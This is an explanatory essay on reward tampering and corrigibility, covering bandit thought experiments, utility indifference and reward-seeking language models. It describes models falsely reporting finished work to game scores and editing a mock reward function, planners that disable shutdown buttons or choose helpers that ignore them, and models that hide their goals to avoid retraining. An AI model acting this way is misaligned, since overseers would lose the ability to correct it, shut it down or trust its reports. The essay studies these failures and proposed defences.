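The tasks used to train most of the agents discussed so far contained no action that changes the display. Suppose an agent trained on ordinary bandits, where each reward depends only on the current arm, encounters the switch as an unlabelled third arm. The agent may try the switch once, see a 0, and return to the other two arms, which now show 1 every time. Given its training, it would naturally conclude that whichever arm it is pulling is excellent, so it could easily settle on the worse one. It would then have tampered by accident and been misled by the altered display. If the display resets for a new episode and the agent keeps its record, it has no reason to go back to the switch, because that arm only ever showed a 0.

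Training that includes actions with delayed benefits, such as standing on a sensor to open a door, could change this. An agent with that experience might notice that the worse arm has shown three 1s in a row since it used the third arm, which would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). It could infer that the third arm improves later rewards and use it first in the next episode. It wouldn't need a concept of a reward display to do this, because the switch would seem like another door sensor.

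Even this wouldn't show that the agent seeks false rewards, since an agent that pursues payouts could use the switch by mistake. To tell these agents apart, an experimenter would have to show the agent the payouts themselves, for example as coins that drop into a tray. If it kept using the switch while the coins became scarcer, it would be putting reward ahead of the task, as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires. An agent like the one that collected hearts through a lifetime of negative rewards would probably ignore both the switch and the display.

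### Language models that game their scoring

Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and ways to cheat them, so they don't have to discover the reward mechanism by accident. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to o1-preview, began to game their scoring after they received feedback in context and reflected on it. On one task, a high score required falsely reporting that important work was complete. The models almost never did this on the first attempt, but with feedback they did it in up to 97% of runs. More capable models generally made the false report more often and in fewer rounds.

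Repeated attempts alone don't explain the increase. GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 independent tries, which puts its underlying rate below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would game the task at least once in ten independent tries less than 0.3% of the time, but it did so in 2% of runs with feedback.

The high figures are for gaming, though, not tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. The model got a high score by making a false report, which the experimenters' scoring rewarded, but it didn't change the scoring itself. In another task, the models could edit a mock version of their own reward function. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did so in response to feedback in context. After fine-tuning on examples of successful gaming, GPT-4o mini edited the function in very rare cases, in two of three training runs. It never did so after fine-tuning on examples collected without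 feedback, but this comparison is weak because two of those three runs ended early when they produced too few examples to continue.

McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that honest work could not earn a high score on any of their tasks. In the ten-step bandit, this is like setting the best arm's reward to zero, which makes the switch worthwhile whenever more than one step remains. Their results show that models can find a dishonest way to get reward when honest work can't earn it, but give little evidence of how often a model would choose dishonesty over an honest option with a reward of 0.8. Some of the models' written reasoning described a plan to deceive, while in other cases the model tried to finish the outstanding work, even though, according to the task, it was too late.

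It is also unclear how much of the change came from the displayed reward. The models saw a low score and a request to reflect on how to improve, and either could have prompted a new approach. A comparison of true, false and missing rewards, like Kwon and colleagues', would help to separate the two effects. Højmark and colleagues measured a related tendency, reward-seeking, in OpenAI's o3 in 2026, but a model can produce what it believes its grader rewards without altering the grader.

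## Can an agent that follows reward be corrected or shut down?

An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, redirection or shutdown by the people in charge of it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The system must tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it builds have to be corrigible too. The paper also gives five conditions for the special case of a shutdown button. Nayebi (2026) restates these conditions as a definition of corrigibility.

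For an agent that reads its reward, corrigibility has three parts, and following reward guarantees at most the first. The first is redirection, which means that the agent takes up a new task when the overseer changes the displayed reward. The second is acceptance of shutdown, which means that it stops when told to and tries neither to prevent the order nor to provoke it. The third is non-interference, which means that it leaves the overseer's means of control alone, including the button, the reward display and the overseer's beliefs.

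### Redirection without retraining

The optimistic case rests on agents like SymLA, which learned to collect traps once traps gave reward. An overseer could give such an agent a new task by changing the reward it receives, without touching its weights. The agent also has no fixed outcome to preserve, since SymLA collected hearts only while they earned reward. The MetaRNN in the same gridworld would have needed retraining to change tasks. Hubinger proposed his altered-reward test in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* partly to learn how to train for corrigibility.

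An agent that sees the change coming is harder to redirect. Suppose it has ten steps left on a bandit arm that gives an average reward of 0.8, and it knows the overseer is about to move it to a task that gives $p$ per step. If blocking the move takes one step, the agent can expect a total reward of $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$ from blocking and $10p$ from accepting. A planner that pursues displayed reward will therefore block the move if $p$ is below 0.72. The overseer can avoid this by displaying a reward above 0.72 per step on the new task.

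An agent that expects a change can also act differently beforehand. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to concertgoers old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to people with wristbands. If the robot maximises the combined reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so it can serve more drinks. This earns an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

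A more basic objection is that anyone who gains control of the display can also redirect the agent. The bandit agent cannot tell its overseer from an attacker like the one Jun and colleagues studied. Whether easy redirection makes the agent safer therefore depends on who can control the display.

### Shutdown with ten steps left

Now suppose that the overseer orders a shutdown with ten steps left. If the agent accepts, it gets no more reward. If it spends one step disabling the button, it can pull the good arm nine more times, for an expected reward of 7.2. A planner that pursues displayed reward will resist, even though it has no attachment to the arm, the task or its own survival. If failure carries no extra penalty, it will resist even with a 10% chance of success, because the expected reward is still 0.72.

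The overseer could penalise resistance. A penalty of more than 7.2 would make the agent accept the shutdown if the penalty were certain to be applied. But Soares and colleagues object that penalties give an agent a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. In their view, a good design wouldn't give the agent an incentive to resist in the first place.

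The alternative is to compensate the agent for stopping, but a fixed bonus doesn't work because it is too small at the start of the episode and too large at the end. Suppose that shutdown always adds 5 to the agent's displayed total. The agent will still resist an early shutdown, because 5 is less than the 7.2 it can get by resisting. If nobody orders a shutdown, it can pull the arm nine times and use the last step to get itself shut down, for a total of $7.2 + 5 = 12.2$ instead of 8.

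A shutdown reward of 0.8 for each remaining step solves both problems. With ten steps left, accepting shutdown is worth 8 and resisting is worth 7.2. Provoking a shutdown wastes a step, so the agent loses 0.8.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference is a general version of this compensation. Soares and colleagues apply it to an agent that takes an action $a_1$, observes whether somebody has pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent has a normal utility function $U_N$ and a shutdown utility function $U_S$, which favours stopping. It maximises

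$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

with the correction

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a press. In the bandit, normal operation is worth 8 and shutdown is worth 0, so the correction is 8. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down when it sees that somebody has pressed the button, and that it won't accept even a small loss in $U_N$ to change the probability of a press.

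However, the agent also has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it can delegate its ten pulls to one of two helper programs. One obeys the button and averages 0.80 per pull, while the other ignores the button and averages 0.81. Even if $U_S$ assigns −100 to a shutdown in which the helper keeps running, the correction becomes $8.1 + 100 = 108.1$ and cancels the penalty. The agent therefore values the second helper at 8.1 whether or not anyone presses the button, and the first at only 8, so it chooses the helper that ignores the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the button as a separate requirement from neither preventing nor causing a press.

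Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent calculates an expected utility of 10. It acts as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent it. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they consider the helper problem harder because it comes from the compensation itself.

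Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the method to redirection. When the agent changes from reward function $R$ to $R'$, it receives a one-time correction of

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R', \pi_A)$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could still have expected under the old reward and $V(R', \pi_A)$ is what it expects under the new one with its own policy $\pi_A$. This cancels what the wristband robot would gain from extra drink sales, so it goes back to judging customers by how old they look. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction is unstable, because the agent would lose nothing by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

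Another approach is to build an agent that plans as if its present reward function will stay in place. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, this agent didn't avoid the user who would change its reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that considers the effects of a change will guard against both accidental changes and the user's changes. They also cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best actions will follow, may ignore these effects. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the actions that actually follow, may take them into account. In a meta-trained agent, though, outer training produces the in-context learning rule, so a designer can't simply choose between these algorithms.

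### Planning and horizon

The shutdown argument assumes that the agent:

- chooses actions for their expected effect on displayed reward;
- knows that shutdown ends that reward;
- knows an action that can prevent shutdown;
- values reward that arrives after the present step.

An agent that discounts future reward can still have an incentive to resist shutdown. With a discount factor $\gamma$, resisting is worth $0.8(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^9)$, which is positive for any $\gamma$ above zero. But discounting makes a penalty for resistance more effective. If resisting also brings an immediate penalty of 1 point, an agent with no discounting still gains 6.2 points by resisting, while an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ loses about 0.2 and should accept the shutdown.

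Some tested agents at least behave as the last assumption requires. The RL² agents of Duan and colleagues gave up early reward to explore. But none of the experiments described so far gave a meta-trained agent a chance to resist shutdown, so they can't show whether these agents meet the other assumptions or how they would respond to being shut down.

An agent that doesn't plan could also learn to resist shutdown through outer training. If some training tasks included a shutdown order and a way to disable the button, resisting would score 7.2 and accepting would score 0, so RL² would reinforce resistance. Adding 0.8 to the training score for each step lost to an accepted shutdown would make RL² reinforce acceptance instead. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer would learn whichever response its oracle gave as the label.

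The timing of a shutdown also matters. An agent that cares only about the current episode loses nothing if it is shut down between episodes. RL² training, however, rewards an agent for its return across a trial of several episodes, so stopping it between trials would be safer. Hubinger proposed a test that could help determine how far ahead an agent cares about reward. The test gives the agent a way to raise its reward in the next episode and measures how much the agent uses it.

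For language models, it is less clear where an episode begins and ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be smaller or larger than one transcript. A model that receives a separate reward for checking its own work has two episodes in one conversation. A model that regards its whole deployment as a single episode has much more reward to lose from being switched off, and more steps in which to prevent it.

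### Robustness slows correction

Even an agent that has no reason to resist may be slow to respond. Suppose an overseer reverses the display of the two-armed bandit to move an agent off its current arm. An agent that is 99% sure of its arm switches after 4 zeros in a row if it trained on accurate displays, but only after 20 if 40% of the displays in its training were false. If the agent also sees ones, the zeros must outnumber them by the same margins.

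After the reversal, the current arm shows a zero on 80% of pulls, so the zeros gain on the ones by an average of 0.6 per pull. The delay is therefore about $4/0.6$ pulls for the first agent and $20/0.6$ for the second. If random flips still affect 40% of displays, the arm shows a zero on only 56% of pulls, and the zeros gain an average of 0.12 per pull.

| Outer training | Display during the correction | Required lead of zeros over ones | Average pulls before switching |
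|---|---|---|---|
| Honest displays | Reversed by the overseer | 4 | 7 |
| 40% of displays false | Reversed by the overseer | 20 | 33 |
| 40% of displays false | Reversed by the overseer, then 40% flipped at random | 20 | 167 |

If the overseer now values the other arm at 0.8 per pull and the current arm at 0.2, each pull during the delay loses 0.6 points. The total loss averages about 4 points in the first row, 20 in the second and 100 in the third.

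Sending a stronger signal might not help. If an overseer sent a reward of −10 to stop the adversarially trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the agent could easily treat such an unusual number as another attack.

This trade-off arises because a legitimate correction and an attack look the same to the agent. An authenticated channel could help by marking the overseer's rewards in a way that nobody else can reproduce. Software outside the agent could check a cryptographic signature and pass the result to the agent as an extra input. If marked rewards are always accurate and 40% of unmarked ones are false, one marked zero provides almost as much evidence as six unmarked zeros. The robust agent could then switch after four marked zeros while remaining just as sceptical of unmarked rewards.

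The agent would have to learn what the mark means. As with hearts and traps, outer training would need to include cases where marked and unmarked rewards disagree, because otherwise the agent could do equally well by ignoring the mark. Even if the agent learned the mark's meaning, it might not act on it, just as Nik Khah's Qwen models usually followed sources they had identified as liars.

Authentication also has limits that better training can't remove. A signature shows who sent a reward, not whether the sender was honest or competent, and anyone who steals the key gains full control. A planner that pursues displayed reward would also have a reason to forge authenticated rewards. The reward channel can let operators redirect an agent quickly and selectively, but whether the agent interferes still depends on its goal.

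### Steering reward-seeking language models

Language models can learn about a reward from a description, so an overseer may not need to display any rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that developers could redirect a reward-seeking model by describing a new reward function in its prompt, with no further training, if the model trusts the description. It recommends that developers always be honest about rewards, at least in a designated trusted section of the prompt. Redwood Research expects that building this trust in training and then exploiting it with a lie in deployment would eventually fail, because advanced models will keep learning from their interactions and will probably discover the deception.

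Højmark and colleagues provide evidence that beliefs about reward can redirect a model on questions more serious than coding style. In one of their tests, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without it. They trained copies of the model on one of two sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. For an early o3 checkpoint, the copies trained on the two sets were about equally honest. For a late checkpoint, their honesty differed greatly, and a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

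So the late checkpoint was easier to steer, towards dishonesty as well as honesty. But Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs by fine-tuning, because models can discount claims in their context. This makes models harder to redirect through the prompt, though it also gives some protection against outsiders. A model that accepted every description of its reward would have the same weakness as the bandit agent.

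*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* acknowledges that if developers can steer a model with reward, others can too. Another AI system or a person trying to take power could promise the model reward in return for its help. The promise would be credible if the plan looked likely to succeed, since rewarding the model afterwards would take few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar point with a hungry dog, which works harder for its trainer's food but is less inclined to help if the trainer isn't watching or if there is spilled food nearby.

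Incentives might influence a model even if whoever offers them never contacts it. Whoever holds power in the future could retroactively reward AI systems that helped them, and a model that expected this might serve the likely winner instead of its developers. This requires the model to value reward that arrives long after its current task. A short-sighted model could still be influenced if it thought it might be in a simulation run by a future power to reward compliance. Redwood Research calls the threat from distant incentives plausible but quite uncertain, and recommends testing whether models trained to seek reward reason this way. A model would have to form detailed expectations about who will control its reward, which goes well beyond responding to a grader's known preferences.

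One proposed defence is to train copies of a model in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. The hope is that this copy will respond only to its developers' incentives. Another is satiation, giving the model most of the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, so that outsiders have little more to offer. In the bandit, this would mean displaying a 1 after every pull, so the reward would no longer steer the agent towards the better arm. Satiation therefore reduces interference but makes the model harder to redirect with reward, and the model's usefulness depends on whether it has other reasons to help.

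Efforts to correct reward-seeking models could also make later models harder to correct. *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training in an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward would set that reward to the maximum, even if it knew that the developers might then not deploy it. In effect, it would accept reward in exchange for being shut down. An influence-seeker, a model whose goal is to keep shaping what the AI does in deployment, would decline the offer and try to look trustworthy. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep discarding or retraining the models that reveal their goals, they may select for models that hide them to avoid removal.
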